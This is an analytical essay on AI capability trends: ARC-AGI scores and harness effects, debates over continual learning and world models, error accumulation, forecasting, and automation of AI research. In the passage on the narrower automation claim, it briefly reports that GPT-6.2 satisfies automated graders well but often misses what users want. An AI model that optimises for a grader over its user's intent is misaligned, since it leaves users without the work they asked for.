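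For years, low scores on ARC-AGI-1 seemed to strongly support the skeptics. ARC Prize, the nonprofit Chollet co-founded to run the tests, reports in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that models went from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. Then a preview of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model trained partly on the public ARC tasks, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times the compute.

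ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but required several rules or steps at once. The average task takes a person about 300 seconds, compared with 30 for the first version. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* puts the human average at 60%. The released o3 was a different model from the preview, so its 3% does not exactly measure the drop between the two benchmarks, but the drop was clearly very large.

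Scores soon recovered, partly for reasons that worried the test's designers. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could generate millions of similar puzzles, have a model solve them, and train on the reasoning behind the solutions that a program confirms. The hidden tasks would then no longer be novel, even without a leak. ARC Prize believes this happened with both versions, deliberately or not. While solving a task, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called the digit 3 green and 6 magenta, matching the standard ARC color code, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code.

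ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal, so it has to press keys or click cells, see what changes, work out what counts as winning and then plan. The designers made the hidden games substantially different from the 25 public ones, and included a game only if at least two of ten ordinary people finished it the first time they saw it.

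The score measures how efficiently the player learns. For each completed level,

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

so an agent that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game the opening level is worth one fifteenth of the total, which means that an agent that matched people on the opening level of every game and then got stuck would score about 7%. The best model at launch scored 0.50%.

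### Eight months of scores

The table combines figures from several ARC Prize publications, mainly *Results*, with o3's score from the source above. All are for hidden tasks that models access through a developer's servers.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 (medium) | 3.0% | — |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | — |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | — | 0.50% |
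| July 9, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| July 24, 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| October 13, 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| November 9, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| November 17, 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100.00% |

On ARC-AGI-1, models took about five years to pass 85%, the threshold for ARC Prize's grand prize. They passed it on ARC-AGI-2 within 15 months, and on ARC-AGI-3 in less than six months if one accepts the higher of Astra's two scores. In March 2026, *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* still described neural models' persistent difficulty with ARC tasks as precisely what its analysis predicted.

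Success on one version of ARC-AGI has been a poor guide to success on the next. GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Sonnet 5.5 on ARC-AGI-2, by 92.5% to 83.9%, but scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 to Sonnet's 72.4%. In November a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2's puzzles and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3's games. These results are roughly what one would expect if much of the skill on ARC-AGI-2 came from practice on similar puzzles. However, the comparison is not clean, because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* accepts results from two test setups, and the setup can affect scores more than the model does.

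### One model, 62.7% and 99.9%

A harness is the software around a model that passes it observations, returns its actions and controls what it can remember. In July 2026, OpenAI criticized ARC Prize's harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once that record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, in which the system summarizes a long conversation so that it can continue. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimated the average human tester's score at 48%.

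According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize defended its approach as the fairest way to compare companies' models. In September, however, it tested GPT-6 Astra with two different harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the Provider Adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning and uses compaction. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, at about $19,000. With its reasoning setting at "none", Astra still reached 96.7% with the Provider Adapter.

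Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores came from different harnesses, and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage made the same mistake. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for two months.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings from independent researchers that the record scores rely on heavy prompt optimization. That describes the Provider Adapter poorly, because its two features are general and OpenAI also uses them in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. ARC Prize has seen a harness built around particular games raise Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game and leave it at 0% on another. No such game-specific harness explains Astra's near-perfect results across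 55 hidden games.

The higher score seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because human testers also remembered their thoughts from one move to the next. The lower score shows a real weakness in deciding what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should also be able to solve the games on the Standard harness.

Under the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more actions than people even after they could finish the games. It now says that once machines have grasped the mechanics, they generally play about as efficiently as people. It calls Astra meaningful progress toward generalization but does not claim it is AGI, because the games are deterministic, closed-ended and tightly bounded. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid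 its human testers about $13 a game plus $5 for each one they finished.

### What is left of the argument

The claim that systems built on language models cannot learn an unfamiliar abstract task from a little experience is now very hard to defend. Skeptics' one remaining argument is that the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only actions within a game, while Chollet's formula also counts practice before the test. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic trained their models on thousands of invented games in the same style, the models acquired the skill much less efficiently than their scores suggest. Outsiders cannot check whether the companies did this. Even so, such training would have had to produce strategies that work in games with unfamiliar rules, which goes well beyond copying even numbers.

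ARC Prize found that Astra kept its notes in a compact algebra of its own, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which actions to take in what order. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds symbolic world models, an approach he had championed for nearly a decade. He found the system impressive but said the key question was how robust this ability is, and he expected many problems on open-ended tasks. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced three days later that AGI had arrived, Marcus objected that Huang had offered no evidence or definition.

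Astra supports Marcus's view that explicit symbols help. It also supports his view that neural networks need a different design if engineers built in a symbolic component, but not if an ordinary language model learned to write symbolic notes through more training, because then the method he criticized produced what he said it lacked. OpenAI has published too little to settle this, as Marcus complains. His argument would become untestable, though, if every failure counted against neural networks and every success was credited to symbols.

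*ARC-AGI-3* makes a narrower claim that holds up much better, that reasoning models can automate a field when the underlying model knows enough about it and a program can check the answers. Coding, mathematics and ARC's games meet both conditions. In other fields, companies must first pay for data and ways of checking results, so they will start where they expect a profit. How general the models become would then depend partly on how much funding each field gets. Zvi Mowshowitz's account of GPT-6.2 in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* is consistent with this. He finds that the model solves extremely hard problems and is good at satisfying an automated grader, but often fails to work out what its user wanted. His account draws on his own impressions and a summary of other users' feedback, so it is much weaker evidence than a controlled test.

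The narrower claim also implies that the best models should at first fail a new kind of task that people find easy and developers have not trained for, and catch up only after months of work. This happened with both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. But ARC Prize designs its tests to expose whatever gap remains, so low scores at launch partly reflect how it chooses tasks. A fairer test would use tasks chosen before anyone knew how models did on them. If a model matched people on those tasks on the first day, the distribution-shift argument would have little support left.

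In late 2024 Marcus also bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would not manage eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. In September 2026 he wrote that, as far as he knew, no system had yet done any of them. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, and two of them are indeed writing a Pulitzer-caliber book and making a Nobel-caliber discovery. Those two could give Marcus two of the three failures he needs to win, but they would be weak evidence about whether models generalize. The list also includes following the plot of a new film and learning almost any new video game within minutes or hours. Most people can do both, so a model that still could not at the end of 2027 would be much better evidence for his view.

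## The case that language models lack learning from experience and a model of the world

A language model that works out an unfamiliar game in an hour normally keeps none of what it learned for the next session. Its weights, the adjustable numbers set during training, are frozen by the developer before customers use the model. Several well-known researchers consider this a more serious defect than mistakes on strange puzzles. Some of them also doubt that any amount of text can teach a model how the world responds to its actions.

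### Sutton's objection to imitation

Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning and won the 2024 Turing Award. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that pretraining only shows a network what people said in various situations. The network learns to predict what a person would say, which he distinguishes from predicting what will happen.

Sutton's argument depends on what counts as knowledge. A chess program can learn that it misjudged a move because it loses the game, but a language model in a conversation gets no signal about which reply was right. Sutton therefore denies that what the model absorbed from text is even prior knowledge, since a prior is a first guess at the truth and needs some truth to be checked against. He also thinks that a system without goals isn't intelligent, and that predicting tokens isn't a goal because it changes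 nothing in the world.

Patel objected that a model predicts something at every token, and that training corrects it when the prediction fails. Sutton replied that the next token is the model's own action, not the world's response to it. His reply is only partly true of pretraining, because the text includes both sides of conversations and the error messages that follow computer commands, and the network has to predict those too. It better describes a released model, which can predict a user's likely answer but whose weights stay the same if the user answers differently.

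RL weakens the argument about goals. Patel pointed to models that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that they had the goal of finding a proof, but replied that mathematics resembles planning with known rules, whereas an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions in the physical world. Coding agents fall between these two cases. When a program they run crashes, they try something else, and training rewards the attempts that pass the tests. Sutton's complaint about goals therefore applies mainly to pretraining, while his complaint that learning stops at release applies to the whole process.

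Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton saw no reason in principle why they couldn't, but he objected based on history and his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that methods that scale with computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. He said that researchers who start with human knowledge get locked into it, and cited the game-playing program AlphaZero, which improved on its predecessor by learning without human games.

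Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, recalls a counterexample from his own work in Patel's *Andrej Karpathy* (2025). OpenAI once tried to train an agent to operate web pages by keyboard and mouse, but it almost never earned a reward, so it had little to learn from. Developers now build such agents on language models, which already represent enough of the world for the agents to succeed some of the time. AlphaZero didn't need a language model because it could easily play millions of games against itself, but few jobs allow that kind of practice.

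The two men also disagree about animals. Sutton thinks that someone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, with language "a small veneer" on top. Karpathy answers that a zebra runs within minutes of birth, so evolution must have built in much of its ability, and he calls pretraining a "crappy evolution" that developers can carry out. Patel replied on Sutton's behalf that three gigabytes of DNA can't specify every connection in a brain, so evolution would mainly supply a way of learning rather than a stock of knowledge. Karpathy thinks pretraining supplies some of both, and would like to remove much of the knowledge.

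### What Sutton would build

Sutton's preferred agent has a policy that chooses actions, a value function that estimates how well things are going, a perception system and a model of what each action will cause. The value function solves the problem of distant rewards. If V(s) is the agent's estimate of its future reward in situation s, r is any reward it has just received and γ is a discount on later rewards, then after each step it computes

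δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s′ is the new situation. Suppose a chess player captures a piece and her estimated chance of winning rises from 50 to 70 percent. With no reward yet and no discount, δ is 0.2, and that reinforces the capture immediately. A founder who hopes to sell her company in ten years can learn from this month's progress in the same way.

Sutton argues that the agent must keep learning because the world is far more complex than any mind inside it, an idea he calls the big world hypothesis. For example, nobody can put every customer's habits into a model in advance. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), he and Javed, his former student and Oak Lab co-founder, also reject synthetic data as a solution. They argue that engineers must decide what data to generate, so an expert has to understand a task before the model can practice it. When the interviewer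 pointed out that newer self-driving companies train largely in simulation, Javed answered that engineers had to find and fix the differences between the simulator and the road. He wants the agent to do that work itself.

In the same interview Sutton said that, perhaps with one odd exception, no system in the field learns a model and then plans with it. That now looks too strong, since years ago MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, learned a model of each game and used it to search ahead. GPT-6 Astra's symbolic notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games also come close to what Sutton asks for. Javed makes the more careful claim that current systems do not plan with abstractions they discovered themselves. Astra's notation may be an exception, depending on how much of Astra's skill came from training on similar games.

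### Learning on the job

Patel draws a more practical conclusion in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He reports spending over a hundred hours trying to get language models to edit transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and rates them five out of ten. His human editors also started out imperfect, but unlike the models, they noticed what worked with his audience and improved.

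Patel compares using a language model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one try. Each student leaves after making a mistake, and the teacher writes instructions for the next one, who has never touched the instrument. He argues that no set of instructions would be good enough. Patel guessed that if progress had stopped in June 2025, AI would have eliminated less than a quarter of white-collar employment, because companies could automate many tasks but would still need people who learn the job.

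Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied below the essay that the difference is one of degree. He thought people mostly learn at work by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which RL could imitate. Current models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but both abilities are improving. He also thought ordinary fine-tuning (a short extra round of training) would solve Patel's podcast tasks, and that models were failing at software engineering for other reasons, such as getting confused.

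Later events support Greenblatt on software. METR's time horizon roughly quadrupled between August 2025 and February 2026, even though models still had no general ability to learn after release. But METR's self-contained tasks hardly test whether an AI video editor would understand Patel's channel after six months as well as a person would, which is his concern.

Patel gave even odds that AI would learn any white-collar job this easily by 2032. An *AI 2027* co-author gave the same odds for the end of 2028, because he expected AI to speed up the research. He imagined developers fine-tuning models on new workplace data every week and eventually every day. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said continual learning may be "not as difficult as it seems", and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Patel expected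 developers to release something they called continual learning in 2026, but thought human-level ability would take another five to ten years, according to a passage quoted by a reader of his Dwarkesh Podcast. A product announcement would fit both Patel's and Douglas's forecasts, so deciding between them would take a record of the same model getting better at one job over several months.

In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel noted that AI developers were paying other companies to build environments where models practice using web browsers and Excel. He argued that this practice is pointless if models will soon learn such things on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. A reader suggested that the practice might itself teach models how to learn. If so, models that have trained in more environments should pick up new tasks faster, without further training,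 which can be tested. Success on ARC-AGI-3's hidden games is some evidence for the reader's suggestion. Practice can also be worth paying for if it earns money during the two or three years before something better replaces it.

### Why developers don't just keep training

A developer could update a model's weights after every conversation, but Javed explains that a network that adjusts all its weights to fit one new example damages what it had already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, avoids this by collecting data from many users and making one update from the whole batch. Javed accepts that this is continual learning, but it doesn't help a customer who wants to teach her own copy something that other users don't need.

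Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable". Ordinary training changes every weight by its gradient (the direction that reduces the error) times one step size α:

Δw = −α × gradient

He wants the system to learn a separate α for each weight. Most weights would barely move, so old knowledge would survive, while a few would change quickly. He would also keep adding new units with random weights and use training to determine which are useful.

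The second idea has experimental support, but for a different problem, which is keeping an old network able to learn new things. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of image apart. With ordinary training, it reached up to 89 percent accuracy on early tasks but only about 77 percent by the two-thousandth, roughly what a simple linear model achieves. Replacing a few little-used units at a time preserved the network's ability to learn. The experiment gives little evidence about whether the network remembers old tasks. Sutton says that combining the two ideas well is work for the next couple of years. Javed adds that developers couldn't apply the methods to an existing model, since the network has to learn how to learn from the start.

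### Whether notes count as learning

Models can also keep information without changing their weights. A long context window holds the text of a session, and a program can save notes for later sessions. Karpathy compares the context to working memory and the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago. A model answers questions about a book much better with the relevant chapter in its context. He thinks that people move some of each day's experience into long-term memory during sleep, and that language models have no equivalent.

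Patel tried to measure the difference. A version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its weights can store about 0.07 bits for each token it read. In use, it sets aside about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context:

320,000 bytes × 8 ÷ 0.07 bits ≈ 35 million

The ratio is hard to interpret. One token carries fewer than 20 bits of information, so most of those 320 kilobytes must hold results that the model computed from its weights and the surrounding text. The number of kilobytes measures how accessible the token is, not how much the model learned from it.

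*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an online essay, argues that long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation could together work like learning on the job. A comment on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* similarly argues that a whole system can learn even if the language model inside it doesn't. Patel thinks summaries lose too much. He had seen Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, undo an improvement the two had worked hard on, because its summary left out the reason for the change.

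Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores partly support each side. Astra scored much lower when it could carry forward only its own notes, which suggests that notes alone lose something important. But the setup that produced its near-perfect score did not update the model's weights either, and it was enough for games that people take minutes or hours to learn.

What a job requires a system to learn probably matters more than where the system stores it. A note can record that a client wants one-page memos, which is enough for a model that can already write them, but it can't convey how to play the saxophone. Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and take two or three years to learn to walk again by watching their feet. Office work involves more learning that fits in notes than surgery does, so notes might help a model a great deal in law or accounting and fail almost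 completely in physical work. Editing for a particular audience is a hard intermediate case, since a good editor often can't say why one clip is better than another.

### How much data a person needs

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the deeper problem is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he compares a competitive programming student who practices for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique with one who practices for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever says models are like the first, only more so. Developers may make this worse by basing RL tasks on the benchmarks they want to do well on. That would help explain why a model can pass hard tests but bring back one bug when asked to fix a second.

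Someone who hears or reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 130 million words by age 18. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is about 85,000 times as many. Yet Sutskever says a teenager knows much less than a model but knows it more deeply, and doesn't make the same mistakes.

Words are not all that a child learns from, however. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist, has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives around two megabytes a second through the optic nerves:

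16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes ≈ 10^14 bytes

At about four bytes a token, Llama 3's training text comes to 6 × 10^13 bytes, so by this count the child has received slightly more data than the model. LeCun concludes that models need to learn from video and other sensory input. But much of the child's visual data is repetitive, and Sutskever notes that a five-year-old who spends most of the time at home sees little variety and can still recognize cars well enough to drive.

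Evolution might explain part of the gap. Sutskever cites LeCun's observation that teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours, and accepts that they start with an excellent visual system. But he doesn't think evolution can explain how quickly people learn mathematics or programming, which their ancestors never did. He takes this as a sign that people have a better learning algorithm. Greenblatt puts the computation in a human lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10^23 operations, and expected training runs to reach 10^27 soon, about 3,300 times as much. If a machine could learn as efficiently as a person with the same amount of computation, developers would already have far more compute than they needed. But he says learning from so little data may take much more computation per example.

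Sutskever divides recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, so he expects a return to research, "just with big computers". Testing research ideas may take little computing power. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom, ran on two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original transformer paper, which introduced the design behind today's language models, used more than 64. Patel replied that the transformer gained acceptance only as people confirmed that it worked at larger and larger scales.

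Sutskever has a financial interest in this view, because his company had raised $3 billion and could not outspend OpenAI. The rapid progress of 2026 counts against the idea that developers had to close the gap in generalization before models could improve much further. It doesn't refute his view, since much of the progress may have come from new methods.

### LeCun's world models

LeCun's alternative starts from the claim that predicting every detail is wasteful. A video model that tries to predict each pixel of a tree in the wind spends most of its effort on leaves whose movement nobody can foresee. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder E turns an observation into a list of numbers that should keep what matters and drop the rest. A second network, P, then predicts the numbers for the next observation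 from the current ones and the action a:

error = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

Here x is the system's current observation and y is its next one. The designers have to prevent E from giving the same numbers for every observation, because the error would then be zero even though the system had learned nothing.

To plan, the system encodes a picture of its goal, predicts the results of many sequences of actions, and picks the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal. It carries out the first action, observes the new state, and plans again. A language model can write a plan, but LeCun argues that it cannot reliably predict the plan's results.

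Assran, Bardes and colleagues tested the design at Meta in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). They trained an encoder on over a million hours of internet video and then a predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. The system controlled arms in laboratories that were not in its training data. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 percent of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65 percent. It needed impressively little robot data, but the tasks lasted seconds, and the researchers did the hardest part of planning the longer ones by supplying pictures of the intermediate steps. The experiment supports LeCun's claim that a learned world model can guide action. It offers no evidence yet that such a system could learn law or software engineering, where language models are already useful. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to build a company around the approach.

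### Whether errors accumulate

LeCun has also offered a mathematical reason why language models must fail on long tasks. If each step goes wrong with probability e, and one mistake ruins the result, then the chance of completing n steps is

P(success) = (1 − e)^n

The chance of completing a task falls exponentially with the number of steps. At an error rate of 1 percent per step, half of 69-step tasks succeed, and cutting the rate to 0.1 percent raises that length to 693 steps. LeCun concluded in lectures from 2023 that no small repair could fix this exponential decline.

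The same formula also gives a reason for optimism. The length at which half of attempts succeed is about 0.69 ÷ e, so cutting errors from 1 percent to 0.1 percent raises accuracy per step by less than one percentage point but makes the achievable task ten times longer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues make this argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). To isolate execution from planning, they gave models a list of words with a number for each, told them which words to look up at every step, and asked for a running total. Larger models stayed accurate for many more steps, even when smaller ones were almost perfect on a single step.

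They also found that models made more errors when their earlier answers contained mistakes, which is worse than the constant error rate LeCun's formula assumes. Larger models had the same problem, but models trained to reason before answering largely avoided it. GPT-5 completed over 1,000 steps in one go, and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432.

The formula's weakest assumption is that every mistake is final. If an agent notices and repairs a fraction c of its errors, the effective rate is e(1 − c). An agent with a 1 percent error rate that repairs nine in ten errors completes 693-step tasks half the time, up from 69-step tasks without repair. Voting also reduces errors. If three attempts at each step fail independently 1 percent of the time, a majority is wrong only about 0.03 percent of the time, and the agent completes tasks of roughly 2,300 steps half the time. Meyerson's team used voting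 to finish the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes about a million moves and requires an error rate below one in a million for even odds of success. A program can rarely check a step in a business negotiation this way, so the argument is stronger there.

METR's time horizons allow a rough test. If every task carried the same constant risk of failure per minute, the 80% horizon would be ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5, or about 0.32, of the 50% horizon. METR's original estimates for three models from 2025, made before it enlarged its set of tasks, were well below that:

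| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 80% horizon at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 25 min | 0.18 | 44 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 162 min | 32 min | 0.20 | 52 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 27 min | 0.09 | 93 min |

The ratios are imprecise, since METR reads both horizons off one fitted curve and its 95% interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from under two hours to over twenty. Still, all three ratios fall on the same side, most likely because tasks of equal length differ greatly in difficulty for a model. Suppose an agent fails at a rate of twice an hour on half its tasks and once in ten hours on the rest. It will succeed 80 percent of the time on 14-minute tasks and 50 percent of the time on 67-minute tasks, a ratio of 0.21, even though its failure rate within each task is constant.

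So the pairs are evidence against a single error rate for all work, but they don't show that errors stop accumulating within a task. They also show that a newer model can succeed half the time on much longer tasks without being reliable on longer tasks. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was nearly 1.8 times as long as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's, but its 80% horizon was slightly shorter. An employer who wanted to leave an agent unsupervised would have gained little from the newer model unless she could tell in advance which tasks it would fail.

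## The case that language models will keep improving and help build their successors

Critics of language models have often misjudged how long a weakness would last. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop". According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he was calling them "alien tools" two months later. In about six months, models went from failing almost every ARC-AGI-3 game to finishing nearly all of them. People who expect language models to keep improving think the remaining weaknesses, including the inability to learn on the job, will be overcome too. They don't have to believe that today's methods are sufficient, because developers can add new ones, as they did with training on human feedback around 2022 and long chains of reasoning in 2024. Capability kept rising through both changes.

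### If language models need a successor

Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that AGI need not be far away even if language models can never become AGI. He thinks the distance depends on how much of the existing method must be replaced. LeCun would keep deep learning and abandon language models, and Marcus would combine deep learning with something else. In Alexander's view, either approach would need one more advance, about as large as the transformer of 2017 or, at most, as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010.

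To estimate the wait, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it has lasted already. If T years have passed since the last such advance, and today is a random moment in the gap between two advances, then

chance of the next advance within t years = t ÷ (T + t)

For an advance on the scale of the transformer, T is nine years, which gives a 25 percent chance within three years and a 50 percent chance within nine. For an advance on the scale of deep learning, T is 16 years, which gives a 25 percent chance within about five years. Many people who think language models are enough to reach AGI also expect it in roughly three to five years, so Alexander concludes that needing a new paradigm is no reason to relax.

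The same formula gives a 25 percent chance that the wait will exceed 27 years for the smaller advance and 48 years for the larger, so it counts equally against being sure that AGI is distant and being sure that it is near. The answer also depends on what counts as a paradigm. If chains of reasoning counted, T would be two years and the next paradigm would be due around 2028, but nobody knows whether an advance of that size would be enough to reach AGI.

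Alexander thinks the formula underestimates the speed of progress. Discoveries may get harder, but the number of AI researchers has grown at a pace he calls unprecedented for a scientific field. Companies could also exploit a discovery faster than before. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, mostly because developers had to scale up, but the chips for the next method are already in place.

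He adds that developers have no reason to leave a method while more computing power still improves its results. If it stops working, he expects "a few months of confusion" while they try the alternatives they already know about, after which progress resumes from where language models stopped, at the old rate. This forecast is the weakest part of his argument. If Javed is right that a network must learn how to learn from the start, a developer might have to train the replacement from scratch. Investors who pay in stages would also see models stall just as they were deciding whether to fund the next, much larger data center. Developers might survive a few months of confusion, but over two years they could lose the funding that the new method needed.

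One of Alexander's own examples, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, shows how this could happen. He describes how turbojets took over from propellers, and ramjets from turbojets, when the earlier engine reached its limit. The airspeed record then stopped at about 3,500 kilometers an hour because, as he understands it, nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop anything better.

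### Whether a trend needs a cause

That essay is mainly a reply to the argument that every exponential eventually flattens into an S-curve. Alexander agrees, but says forecasters tend to predict the flattening too early. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off, and energy forecasters did the same with the growth of solar power. In early 2026 a team from Wharton fitted several curves to METR's time horizons and predicted a slowdown, and the next model beat the prediction. Alexander picked these cases because the forecasts failed, so they don't show how often such forecasts fail.

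He recommends Lindy's law as the default when nobody understands the process behind a trend. The scaling of language models has lasted seven years, counting from 2019, so the chance that it ends within the next two is 2 ÷ (7 + 2), or 22 percent. In his view, anyone who expects an earlier end should offer a model of what will cause it.

Skeptics answer that people who expect the trend to continue have the same duty. Anthropic's run rate rose about 300-fold in three years, from $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion in 2026. At that pace it would reach $2.7 quadrillion by 2032, more than 24 times the world's present output. Everyone rejects this forecast because they can see what would prevent it. The skeptics also object to treating today as a random moment in the trend. People tend to ask how long a trend will last once it has become spectacular, and Lindy's law implies that it is half over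 whenever they ask.

The argument that language models will keep improving rests on a causal explanation as well as past trends, which skeptics are right to call weak evidence by themselves. Models improve because companies build more computing power and researchers find better methods, and both currently require growing sums of money. Continued progress therefore depends on growing funding unless AI systems can take over much of the research.

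### Mathematics as a test of discovery

To help build their successors, models would have to discover things nobody has told them. Mathematics is a good place to look for this ability because people, and sometimes programs, can check the results.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level math problems. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of its 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent and then solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Between the two scores, Epoch had corrected errors that affected 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 to 43 problems, but corrections can't explain most of a rise that large. The problems' writers already knew the answers, so a high score shows that a model can do very difficult mathematics, but not that it can find new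 mathematics.

OpenAI's October 2026 release of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model bears more directly on discovery. Many include proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a program check every step. Readers of those proofs don't have to trust OpenAI or the model on the logic, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claimed theorem and judge whether the theorem matters. OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Until specialists have read the manuscripts, their number is better evidence of how much the model can write than of how much it has discovered.

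### How much AI research AI already does

CORE-Bench, a public test, comes fairly close to research work. A model must reproduce the results of a published paper using the paper's code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and saturated the test fifteen months later. The company adds that such tests cannot measure how much AI speeds up AI development, which requires evidence from inside the laboratories.

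Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026. Its R&D Automation Index rates research tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, the AI does large chunks of the work under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, and that over 90 percent was at AL3 or above. None was fully autonomous. So about two thirds of Anthropic's AI research still needed a person to direct the AI closely. The headline of Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, could mislead, because a person still supervises that work. Anthropic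 used its own models to assign the ratings.

A share of the work is different from a gain in speed. If AI makes a fraction f of a project s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, Amdahl's law gives the overall gain:

speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s)

If 26 percent of the work takes 26 percent of the time, and Claude reduces that time to nothing, the whole project would still run only 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic has run into this limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human code review as the company's new bottleneck. AI can help with review too, but somebody must then decide how much to trust its reviews.

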